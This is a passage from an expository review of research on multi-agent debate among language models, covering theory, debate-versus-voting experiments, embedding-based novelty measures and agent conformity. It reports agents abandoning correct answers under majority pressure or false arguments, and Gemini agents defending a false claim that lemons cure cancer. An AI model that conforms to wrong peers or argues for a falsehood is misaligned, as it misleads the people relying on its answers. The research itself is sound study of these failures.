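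The condition on average belief holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when each reads only its neighbours. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, where only one answers correctly at first. After the first exchange, the agent opposite the correct one has a belief of 0.2 and the others 0.4. Its belief is then expected to rise, because its neighbourhood's average is higher, while the beliefs of two others are expected to fall. The panel's average is expected to stay at 0.35. A similar result holds for agents that start with different beliefs but have equal total weights and all read one another. The weaker agents' expected gains equal the stronger agents' expected losses.

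Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking individual agents' average accuracy across rounds. It barely changed on many tasks. Qwen's accuracy on common-sense questions, for example, stayed between 82.3% and 83.4% for five rounds. But its accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and Llama's on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds. The measurements also start after the first exchange, at what the paper calls round 1. Qwen agents solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems when working alone but only 54.0% in round 1, so the first exchange may have lowered their accuracy considerably, which the theorem does not predict.

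### What the theorem assumes

Agents in the model only count answers. They don't follow the reasoning in a response, check a calculation or reconsider the question, and they give a careful solution the same weight as a guess. Real agents can do better. In the gem problem, one agent first answered 225 and the other answered 595. Counting one answer on each side would have given the first agent no reason to switch, but it corrected its number of rubies after seeing the other agent's solution.

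This assumption also limits what dividing the evidence can achieve. Suppose five agents read five different documents but send one another only their answers, which each recipient counts. The documents affect the agents' starting beliefs, and a vote may benefit because their errors are less correlated. But with equal total weights and all-to-all exchange, the panel's average belief in the right answer still has no tendency to rise during the debate. Private evidence helps the discussion only if agents send it or if recipients can infer from an answer what its author read. The ideal reasoners of the previous section made such inferences, but an agent that only counts answers cannot.

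The case for voting also depends on assumptions. Choi and colleagues prove a version of Condorcet's theorem for questions with several possible answers. It still requires the agents to answer independently, but the right answer only has to be the most probable one, even if its probability is well below one half.

To improve on plain debate, an agent has to give right answers more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this could help by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen's average accuracy rose to 82.9% after five rounds, but this method requires already knowing the answers. They also tried two practical substitutes that favoured the previous round's majority answer. These raised the accuracy of two-round debate from about 74% to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

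### Weighing answers instead of counting them

Having agents report how sure they are can give right answers more influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, each agent sends a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer, and the mathematical model adds that confidence to the weights instead of a count of one. If agents tend to report more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round. For example, if the five peers in the earlier example report a confidence of 0.8 in right answers and 0.5 in wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.64.

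Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the experimenters trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B to report their confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence scores. They also started the debates from a more varied set of first answers. With both changes, five agents debating for five rounds beat the vote on all eight test sets for both models. On graduate-level science questions, debate among Llama agents scored 35.2% and the vote scored 29.0%.

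Much of that gain may come from the training rather than from the confidence scores. Llama trained to choose the best answer, with the same varied start but no reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.0% on the science questions. The paper also reports only one voting result per model, apparently from untrained copies, so it does not show how well the trained agents would have done by voting.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a different term to the model, a private critique that each agent makes after reading the other responses. The critique adds a fixed amount of weight, *m*, to the agent's belief. If it puts *b* of that weight on the right answer on average, its advantage is *b* − *mp*, where *mp* is the weight that answer would get from a split in proportion to the agent's current belief. The expected belief rises by this advantage divided by the new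 total weight. In the running example, suppose the critique adds a weight of 2. A split of 1.2 to 0.8 matches the current belief, so the expected belief doesn't change. A split of 1.6 to 0.4 has an advantage of 0.4, and the new total weight is 12, so the expected belief rises by 0.033. The same advantage in the next round would add only 0.021, because the total weight has grown. This would explain why debates often improve at first and then level off.

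Liu and colleagues trained a model to be a better critic by showing it two of its own solutions to a maths problem, one with its most common answer and one with the runner-up. They rewarded it for reaching the right answer after reading both. They then compared one round of five-agent debate with a vote on the agents' first answers, averaging scores over four maths benchmarks. With ordinary maths training, Qwen3-8B scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after debate. With the critique training, it scored 56.7% and 61.6%, so the effect of debate relative to voting changed from −0.6 to +4.9 points. For Qwen3-4B, the effect changed from +0.1 to +3.5 points.

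These averages give small competition sets the same weight as MATH500, which has 500 problems. On MATH500, debate raised the trained Qwen3-8B's score by only 0.2 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 1.1. Debate also used ten responses, while the vote used five. A larger vote, with 32 answers on three of the benchmarks and four on MATH500, did better still, averaging 65.0% for the trained Qwen3-8B. The paper does not report a vote among ten answers, which would be the fair comparison.

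Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a more optimistic theory, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. The theory assumes that a hidden concept, roughly the correct understanding of the question, underlies the responses, and that the responses are independent once the concept is known. For each possible concept, each agent multiplies together the probabilities of all the responses under that concept. A response that fits the true concept better than any other is a "correct seed", and under some further conditions a debate that starts with one is more accurate than the initial vote.

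For example, suppose there are two equally likely concepts, and four of five agents give the same wrong answer. Each wrong response is 1.2 times as probable under the wrong concept as under the right one, while the fifth agent's careful solution is ten times as probable under the right one. Multiplying these ratios gives odds of about 4.8 to 1 for the right concept, although the vote is four to one against it. If each wrong response were instead twice as probable under the wrong concept, the odds would be 16 to 10 for the wrong concept.

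The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that agents can recognise how well a response fits the truth, while Choi and colleagues assume that agents only count responses. The independence assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, whose errors are strongly correlated.

Yoa and colleagues concluded that agents should debate only when it is likely to help. In their system, one agent answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the probabilities it gave to its own answer suggest doubt. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MATH500, this scored 87.2%, compared with 80.0% for one agent, 86.4% for a vote among seven and 74.8% for ordinary debate among three. It used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote. Ordinary debate did better with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,324 hard maths problems, where it beat the vote by 86.4% to 84.7% but used two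 and a half times as many tokens. These experiments did not record which panels started with a correct seed, so they do not test Hu and colleagues' theory directly.

### The supply of right answers

A panel can choose an answer only if an agent proposes it at the start or finds it during the debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* therefore draws ten first answers and keeps five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

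A varied start can also weaken a correct majority. If eight of ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps both wrong answers and only three right ones, so the share of right answers drops from 80% to 60%. The paper's proof that variety helps assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers grows. In the experiments, untrained agents with a varied start beat the vote on most test sets, though they had ten first answers to draw on. On the full MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects, they did worse than the vote with both models, by 2.1 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama.

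Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, published in October, separate the supply of right answers from the panel's ability to pick them out. They define *recoverable headroom* as the share of questions on which at least one agent proposes the right answer but the vote goes to a wrong one. Debate's gain over the vote is then

headroom recovered + new right answers found − right votes lost.

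Suppose a vote among the copies gets 70 of 100 questions right. On another 12, at least one copy gives the right answer but is outvoted, and on the remaining 18 no copy gives it. If debate corrects 6 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but makes 3 of the 70 wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 correct answers. This formula is true by definition, and it shows where a debate gained or lost.

Zhao and colleagues also made one of the fairer comparisons, between a vote among 20 answers and a debate among four agents with a matched budget. They used Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which are newer than the models Choi and colleagues used but still small for late 2026. Ordinary debate scored higher on average, by 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen and by 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo. Debate's lead with Qwen shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8 without 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Its lead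 with OLMo does not depend on those questions, but voting did better there on both maths benchmarks.

Researchers made many slightly different agents by adding small random changes to one model's weights, then picked four that tended to succeed on different questions. Over five runs, debate among these agents beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and the selection method.

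Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of a better final choice by applying the same final procedure, a vote followed by a judge, to the agents' answers at different stages. The procedure raised accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the first answers. Accuracy was 78.3% when it was applied after two rounds of discussion and 78.5% after three, so the discussion itself added about two percentage points. In controlled tests of peer influence, the agents also responded to sound reasoning after the experimenters had removed the stated answers, which they could not have done if they only counted their peers' answers.

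Debate can lower a panel's accuracy even when there is room to improve. On MATH500, all four kinds of OLMo panel that Zhao and colleagues tested could have gained 3 to 6 points, but each scored lower after debate than in its initial vote.

### Logic puzzles

A right answer held by a minority should be easiest to recover when agents can check it. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested this with puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Each agent first reads every character's statement and assigns all the roles on its own. The agents then discuss one character at a time, and each may revise its answer for that character after hearing the others. Finally, they vote on each character's role separately, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

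The default panel used three different models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the main results do not come from copies of one model. The table shows the percentage of puzzles with every role right.

| Characters | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
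| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

These gains are far larger than any on the question sets above, but the initial vote was an unusually weak baseline. It did worse than the average agent, probably because voting on each role separately can combine parts of different solutions that don't fit together. The average agent's improvement is better evidence that debate does more than count votes, because counting alone would have left the panel's average roughly where it started.

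Part of that improvement may come from the extra work rather than the exchange, because the procedure makes each agent reconsider every character in turn and the study has no condition in which agents do so alone. Its regression analysis linked higher final accuracy to better first answers and larger panels. Neither a second pass through the characters nor letting agents see one another's confidence scores made a significant difference. The models were not trained to use those scores, unlike the agents in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*.

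The study also shows that some agents rarely resist a wrong majority. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one panel. Though uncommon, these corrections had the strongest positive link with the final score of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked.

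## Whether new arguments add new content

Agents can produce new text in every round of a debate, even when they have nothing new to add. A later argument may point out an overlooked detail or a missed inference, or it may only paraphrase an earlier one. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure which happens, one using a panel that checked facts and the other using panels that began by defending a false claim.

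### A panel of fact-checkers

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three agents a claim and a passage of evidence and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. All three ran on GPT-5.5 Chat, an OpenAI model, but their prompts gave them different roles. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked names, quantities and relations. Working alone, each agent first gave a verdict, a confidence score and its reasons. It then read the first-round arguments and could revise its verdict. A fixed rule then selected the majority verdict, and the skeptic had a veto only when no two agents agreed.

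No agent could tell the others about a source they lacked, so Ji distinguished two ways a second round might change the result. In *evidence expansion*, an agent contributes evidence or an independent inference that was missing from the first round. In *recalibration*, the agents apply a stricter or looser standard to the same evidence. Suppose the claim is that a bridge opened in 1932, and the passage says that builders finished it in 1931 and traffic began the following spring. An agent adds an inference if it works out that the following spring was in 1932, but only asks for a stricter standard if it argues for rejecting the claim because the passage never states the year.

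Ji ran the panel on 1,950 examples from six datasets and compared it with a single GPT-5 mini agent that read the same material. The evidence supported the claim in half of the examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent and differences in percentage points. The last two columns show the change in the share of supported claims accepted and in the share of unsupported claims rejected.

| Dataset | GPT-5 mini alone | Panel | Difference | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
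|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (small factual edits) | 76.8 | 85.3 | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed (four claims joined) | 48.5 | 50.5 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved text) | 63.8 | 65.8 | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval (question answering) | 82.4 | 82.9 | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8 | 80.9 | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3 | 76.9 | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

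The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact were statistically reliable, but the other three differences could be due to chance. Ji interprets the last two columns as signs of recalibration. That fits RAGTruth and WiCE, where the panel rejected more supported claims and more unsupported ones. It fits VitaminC less well, because the panel accepted many more supported claims but hardly any more unsupported ones, which suggests it was also better at telling them apart. On SciFact both shares fell, which a stricter or looser standard alone would not cause. More abstentions could, since the scoring counted them as errors.

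A more serious problem is that these figures compare two different models. GPT-5.5 Chat may have a different standard from GPT-5 mini, whether or not its copies talk to each other. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation. When a reasoning model replaced GPT-5 mini as the reference, the reported difference on VitaminC changed from +8.5 to −1.3 points. The study did not test a single GPT-5.5 Chat agent with the same evidence, which would be needed to isolate the effect of debate.

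Two smaller tests kept the model fixed. On WiCE, the panel scored 83.6% when agents could read the whole previous round and 78.8% when Ji hid it. This is the study's closest test of the exchange itself, and the result favours discussion, although the paper gives no margin of error for it. The other test varied the speaking order, and accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2%. Across the datasets, panels tended to reject more claims when the skeptic spoke first and accept more when the advocate did. Changing the order adds no evidence, so a panel's standard for accepting claims can evidently shift without new content.

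### How new the second round was

To measure novelty directly, Ji used an *embedding model*, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts that discuss similar things in similar words tend to get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists and gives 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Ji used a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare each second-round argument with the first-round text available to its author. Ji scored each comparison with a formula from *ROSCOE* (2022), a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning. The formula rescales cosine similarity to (1 + cosine)/2. If novelty is one minus this score, it equals (1 − cosine)/2, which is 0 for an exact repetition and 0.5 for an unrelated text.

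Across about 61,000 observations, the median novelty was 0.068, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.86 under this formula. One argument in twenty scored above 0.347. Ji concludes that a typical second-round argument stays close to what the panel has already said, and that recalibration explains more of the panel's behaviour than evidence expansion does.

The median is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how a pure rewording, or an argument known to contain a new inference, would score. Agents that discuss one claim will also repeat its names and numbers, which keeps every score low. A related result is also ambiguous. Arguments with higher "informativeness" scores were slightly less often correct (correlation −0.21), and Ji suggests that this is because new material appears more often on difficult items. But in *ROSCOE* a high informativeness score means that the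 reasoning closely matches its source, so the correlation may instead mean that new material appears less often on difficult items.

Ji also tested whether better role descriptions would help. A language model used the panel's failures to write seven alternative versions of the prompts. On 120 new items, the best version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, or seven more right answers. The original panel had abstained on all seven of those items, so the new prompts changed when the panel gave a verdict. Accuracy also rose by 5.0 points on a second set of 120 items, but the first gain was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven alternatives.

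The panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong under every prompt, and 40 of those were supported claims that it rejected. The 120 items were probably harder than usual, since the original panel averaged about 74% across the six full datasets. Still, different roles did not make the agents' errors independent. The advocate and the domain expert had an error correlation of 0.86 over all datasets, versus 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate. When the advocate and the expert were wrong together, they formed a majority, and the skeptic's veto did not apply. Ji suggests trying different models or giving agents different evidence, but tested neither.

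### Five agents and a false claim

In Ji's study, a useless repetition and a brief, decisive correction could receive the same low novelty score. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) avoided part of this problem by measuring the variety of the agents' replies separately from the agents' positions on the question.

Each panel had five copies of one model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the models of late 2026. The agents discussed a false claim as if it were settled, for example that eating only lemons can cure all forms of cancer. In each turn, all five read the discussion so far and replied at the same time. After four turns, the program added a correction, which for the lemon claim was that oncologists do not consider lemons a cure. A panel counted as "recovered" if its later replies contained at least two expected keywords and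 a judge model decided that the group had accepted the correction. Every agent saw the correction, so none had to pass on a private fact. The study had no single-agent condition.

In the main test, the program also checked whether the replies clustered unusually tightly. If they did, it sent the agents a message saying that they were agreeing too quickly and that each had to name a distinct flaw, blind spot or counterfactual. The message contained no facts about the claim.

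The clustering measure scales the embeddings of the five replies to length one, then computes their average and the mean squared distance of the replies from it. The "coherence index" is one divided by that distance, so tighter clusters score higher. For five replies, the mean squared distance equals 0.8(1 − *c*), where *c* is the average cosine similarity between pairs of replies. GPT-4o-mini's average index of 13.0 before the correction therefore means that *c* was about 0.90. Demands for dissent spread the replies out only slightly. They lowered GPT-4o-mini's index by 2.16 on average, which from that starting point would bring *c* down to about 0.88. Gemini's index fell by 1.26, again a change of about 0.02 in *c*.

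A separate model judge scored the group's stance from −3, for strong support of the false claim, to +3, for strong rejection. Arman instructed the judge to give −3 to five agents who defended the claim for five different reasons. Another prompt sorted individual replies into three categories. A reply "conceded" if it gave up both the claim and the reasoning behind it, and "reformulated" if it defended the claim with a new argument. The remaining replies hedged or changed the subject.

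The table gives recovery rates over 310 discussions per condition and the classification of 160 replies that followed a demand for dissent.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery without demands for dissent | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Recovery with dissent when replies clustered | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Recovery with dissent at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Replies that conceded | 49% | 2% |
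| Replies that reformulated the claim | 24% | 94% |
| Other replies | 27% | 4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, demanding dissent when replies clustered raised recovery by 17.7 points, but this timing was not reliably better than random timing. Giving the five agents permanent roles, such as contrarian and synthesiser, lowered recovery by 8.1 points. With Gemini, demanding dissent did not help with either timing, and the difference in effect between the two models was statistically significant.

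In the lemon discussion, Gemini agents responded to the demand with several explanations of how lemons supposedly cure cancer. These included alkalinity, acidity and autophagy, the process by which cells break down and reuse their own parts. The arguments differed in more than wording, but none contained evidence for the claim or a response to the correction. An observer who counted distinct arguments would have seen a lot of disagreement, even though all the agents gave the same wrong answer.

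Arman does not claim that the wider spread of replies caused the recoveries. The message asked agents to look for flaws, which could make them reconsider the claim directly. The program intervened only when replies were unusually tightly clustered, so they would probably have spread out somewhat anyway. The Gemini agents may also have treated the task as a game, since the experiment invited them to elaborate on the claim. Their replies show what the panel argued, which is what matters to someone using its output, but not what a Gemini agent would say if asked plainly about lemons and cancer.

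The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which was also the model used in one of the panels. When Arman had a Gemini model rescore a tenth of the discussions, its scores also showed no gain for the Gemini panels, and it accepted fewer of their recoveries than GPT-4o-mini had. One person then checked 52 turns and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's stance on 81% of them, but on only 66% of the 29 turns on which the two models had disagreed. Nobody checked the sorting of replies in this way. Occasional sorting errors can't explain the gap between 94% and 24%, though the 160 replies followed only 32 demands for dissent and are not independent.

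### Newer models

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports a similar gap between disagreeing and changing position in models from 2026. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They debated 50 opinion questions in pairs, and both agents in a pair read the same question and each other's replies. In one test, Qian secretly instructed an agent to oppose its partner's last message. The share of partners that replied with qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. But partners changed their chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when the other agent argued freely.

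Keeping one's option was an error in the lemon discussion, but it isn't one on opinion questions, which have no correct answer. An agent can also keep its option while its reasoning or confidence changes, and a measure that records only final answers would miss those changes. In one exchange, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra criticised two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both criticisms and rewrote its case but kept its answer. Forced opposition also made Qwen less sure of its earlier statements, which it rated 5.54 out of 7 after reading the opposing argument and 6.76 after reading filler text of similar length.

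Written answers can also exaggerate how much an agent has changed its view. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers pushed agents towards wrong answers to questions that required two facts in sequence. Some agents gave in, but their internal activity showed that they were still computing the first fact needed for the right answer. The paper cautions that this does not prove the agents believed it.

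### What embedding distance measures

Both Ji and Arman used embeddings to judge how much the agents' texts differed, but a text can gain or lose a decisive fact while its embedding hardly changes. Adeola (2026) tested this in *Focus On Facts*, using a language model to produce two altered versions of each passage. One changed a fact, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one, but kept nearly all the wording, while the other kept the facts and changed the wording. A small embedding model placed the version with the changed fact closer to the original than it placed the reworded one in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

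The average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for the changed fact and 0.827 for the faithful rewrite. The formula above converts these to novelty scores of 0.004 and 0.087. A rewrite that added nothing would count as more novel than Ji's median second-round argument, and a changed fact would score close to zero. The comparison is only illustrative, because Ji used a different embedding model and Adeola's rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But the changed version was also closer to the original on average in the quarter of cases with the least lengthening. Special training raised the share of correct rankings from 0.42% to 29.37%.

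Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why this happens so often. Reversing an instruction may take one word, while a faithful paraphrase usually changes most of the words. In one instruction, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.96. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Embeddings carry some information about meaning, but differences in wording can outweigh it. The tests used only ten pairs of each kind per task.

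Light rewording causes less trouble. *MOLDCAST* (2026) used near-identical Wikipedia sentences that support opposite verdicts on a claim, and paraphrased them by translating them into German and back. Ordinary cosine similarity ranked the contradicting sentence above the paraphrased original for only 1.2% of the test queries. The sentences came from VitaminC, the dataset where Ji's panel had its largest advantage. A single edited fact can decide the verdict there, and an agent needs only a few words to point it out. Those words would add little to the novelty score of a long argument, so the measure may be least reliable when the verdict depends on a brief observation.

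Embedding distance can also increase when only the wording changes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked people whether pairs of correct solutions to a maths problem used the same approach. They had a model reword the solutions without changing the approach, for instance by writing *y* = *mx* + *b* as *mx* − *y* + *b* = 0. The rewording pushed solutions with the same approach farther apart than solutions with different approaches. The distance measures were also worse at detecting a different approach when solutions to a problem had many words in common. Agents on a panel share a question and often a document, so their texts may look alike even when one of them has noticed something new.

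These faults weaken Ji's novelty result more than Arman's main finding. Ji used a low embedding distance as evidence that the second round added little, which the distance cannot establish. The rescued abstentions and the effects of speaking order are better evidence of recalibration. Arman used embeddings only to choose when to demand dissent and to check that the replies had changed. The finding that Gemini agents kept defending the false claim depends instead on the model that read their replies.

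### Comparing claims instead of whole texts

A more direct test of novelty would break each argument into claims and check which are new. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, developed such a method to measure how varied language models' answers are. One model lists the claims in a text, and another groups two claims together only if each follows from the other. They also used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but only to find likely matches for the second model to check. With this method, a sentence about magnesium and one about beryllium should count as different claims, however similar their embeddings are, and a long-winded restatement should add no new claims.

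In a debate, this method could count the second-round claims that match nothing from the first round. It would mistake some repetitions for new claims, since Wright and colleagues estimate that about 14% of the claims their method left out of a group belonged in it. It would also count alkalinity, acidity and autophagy as three new claims about lemons. Someone would still have to check whether each new claim is supported by the evidence and relevant to the answer. A language model can also rate directly how far the evidence behind two arguments overlaps, but such ratings need testing too. Researchers could test any of these measures by giving one agent a fact that the others lack and checking whether the measure detects when that fact enters the discussion.

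## What makes an agent change its answer

An agent that changes its answer after reading other agents' messages may have learned something from them, followed the majority, or just answered differently the second time. Suppose an agent first answers 560 to the gem problem, reads that a peer got 595, and switches to 595. It might have found its mistake by reading the peer's working, copied the peer's number, or corrected itself on a second attempt regardless of the message. To tell whether the message mattered, an experimenter has to know how the same agent answers a second time without it.

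### Asking again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this comparison with five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Working separately, the agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. They disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 went on to the next stage. That gave 5,200 answers to follow, five per question.

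Each agent then answered again under three conditions, starting each time from the same first answer. In the first, it saw only the question and its own earlier answer. In the second, it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider. Every agent could read the whole question throughout, so none had private evidence.

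| | First answers | Reconsider alone | See peers' answers | See answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers changed | – | 37.0% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Individual accuracy, 1,040 disputed questions | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Majority vote, all 4,900 questions | 76.22% | 77.35% | 77.18% | 77.35% |
| Tokens per question, including first answers | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

In a study by Hao and colleagues, agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered with no information from peers. The researchers therefore count a change as *strict conformity* only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer when it could see the peers' answers. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when alone, 960 (29.3%) met this definition. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing only its peers' answers but adopted one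 of them when it could also read their reasoning. A switch can count as strict conformity even if the new answer is correct or the agent had a good reason to change.

Even the 29.3% probably includes some chance changes, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. When agents saw their peers' answers, they changed 1,094 answers that they had kept when alone, but kept 581 that they had changed when alone. If the peers had no effect, these two numbers would be about equal. The difference of 513, about a tenth of all the answers, is a more cautious estimate of the extra changes that peers caused. It may be too low, since peers who agree with an agent can stop it from changing.

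The wording of the request also affects how often an agent changes its answer. On 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers without seeing their peers' answers. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in this control condition, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it could see its peers' answers. Without the control, an observer might have attributed those changes to the peers.

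### Corrections and new mistakes

Of the 960 cases of strict conformity, 349 were changes from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Among the 487 agents that switched only after reading the reasoning, 146 corrected a mistake and 166 gave up a right answer.

On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 45.9% after agents exchanged full reasoning, but more than half of that gain also appeared when they reconsidered alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 77.35% of the time in both conditions, although exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107.

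More accurate agents do not always produce a more accurate vote. If four agents are right and the fifth switches to their answer, individual accuracy rises but the vote stays the same. The margin of error for the difference between the two votes is ±0.59 percentage points. That equals about 2.8 points on the disputed questions, the only ones the exchange could affect, so the exchange could still modestly help or harm the vote.

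*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control with panels of three copies of a small open-weight model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B). After three rounds of debate, the majority answer was 0.5 to 1.2 points more accurate than the initial vote, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. But all three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after three rounds of reconsidering alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points.

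Batra and colleagues also ran twelve rounds on some questions and measured how strongly the agents' successes and failures correlated. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that reconsidered alone.

### The pull of numbers

Peers often had no right answer to offer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, agents kept 1,811 wrong answers when alone. No peer had the right answer in 49% of these cases, and a majority of peers had it in only 11%.

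Hao and colleagues studied the effect of correct peers directly by inventing the peers' answers on 250 questions. For each question, they chose an agent that had started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, then showed it the invented answers of four peers without any reasoning.

| Correct peers out of four | Agents that gave the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
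| Three | 89.2% |

The first step compares two cases to test whether agents can use correct information. Three peers give the same wrong answer in both cases, while the fourth peer's answer changes from a different wrong answer to the right one. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points with this change, so some agents recognised the right answer when they saw it.

Adding a second correct peer raised accuracy by another 47.2 points. The right answer was already in the prompt, so most of this gain must come from the change in how many peers backed each answer, which gave the right answer another supporter and ended the wrong majority. But agents did not only count. With two correct peers and two wrong ones, counting gives no reason to prefer the right answer, yet 61.2% of agents chose it.

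Peer support mattered just as much in the real exchanges. Among agents that had kept a right answer when alone, those with no peer who agreed with them switched to a wrong answer 68% of the time after seeing the others' answers, and 96% of the time after also seeing their reasoning. When three of the four peers agreed with them, only about 6% switched in either condition. Agents with wrong answers were somewhat more likely to switch. After adjusting for the number of peers who shared the agent's answer, 33% of wrong agents with at least one correct peer adopted the right answer, while 24% of right agents adopted a wrong one.

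Following the majority can be sensible, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. An agent that treats each copy's answer as independent evidence therefore gives the majority too much weight.

Models also follow majorities when the question has no right answer. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, gave six models a preference for displaying either an apple or a banana, told them that others preferred the other fruit, and asked them to vote. Some prompts included details that had no bearing on which fruit was better. Four models followed the others more often when told that the ballot would show their names. A fifth, GPT-5.1, did so when also told that the vote would affect later evaluations.

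### Reasons in a peer's message

A peer's reasoning can change an agent's answer even when the reasoning is unsound. In another test, Hao and colleagues presented GPT-4o with a correct answer as its own earlier answer and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw only the peer's answer, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question.

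These rates are far higher than they would be in an ordinary debate, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. In about half of the cases, the answer they presented to GPT-4o as its own was not the one it had originally given. The false arguments were also longer than the generic text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted the wrong answer less often, but the false arguments still misled them more than the generic text did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to switch after generic text than after a bare claim that the wrong answer was correct.

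Batra and colleagues removed either the stated answer or the reasoning from a peer's message. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning alone moved the agent's preference towards the peer's answer about twice as far as the answer alone did. This does not show that the agent had checked the argument, since reasoning often makes the peer's answer obvious even when it is not stated.

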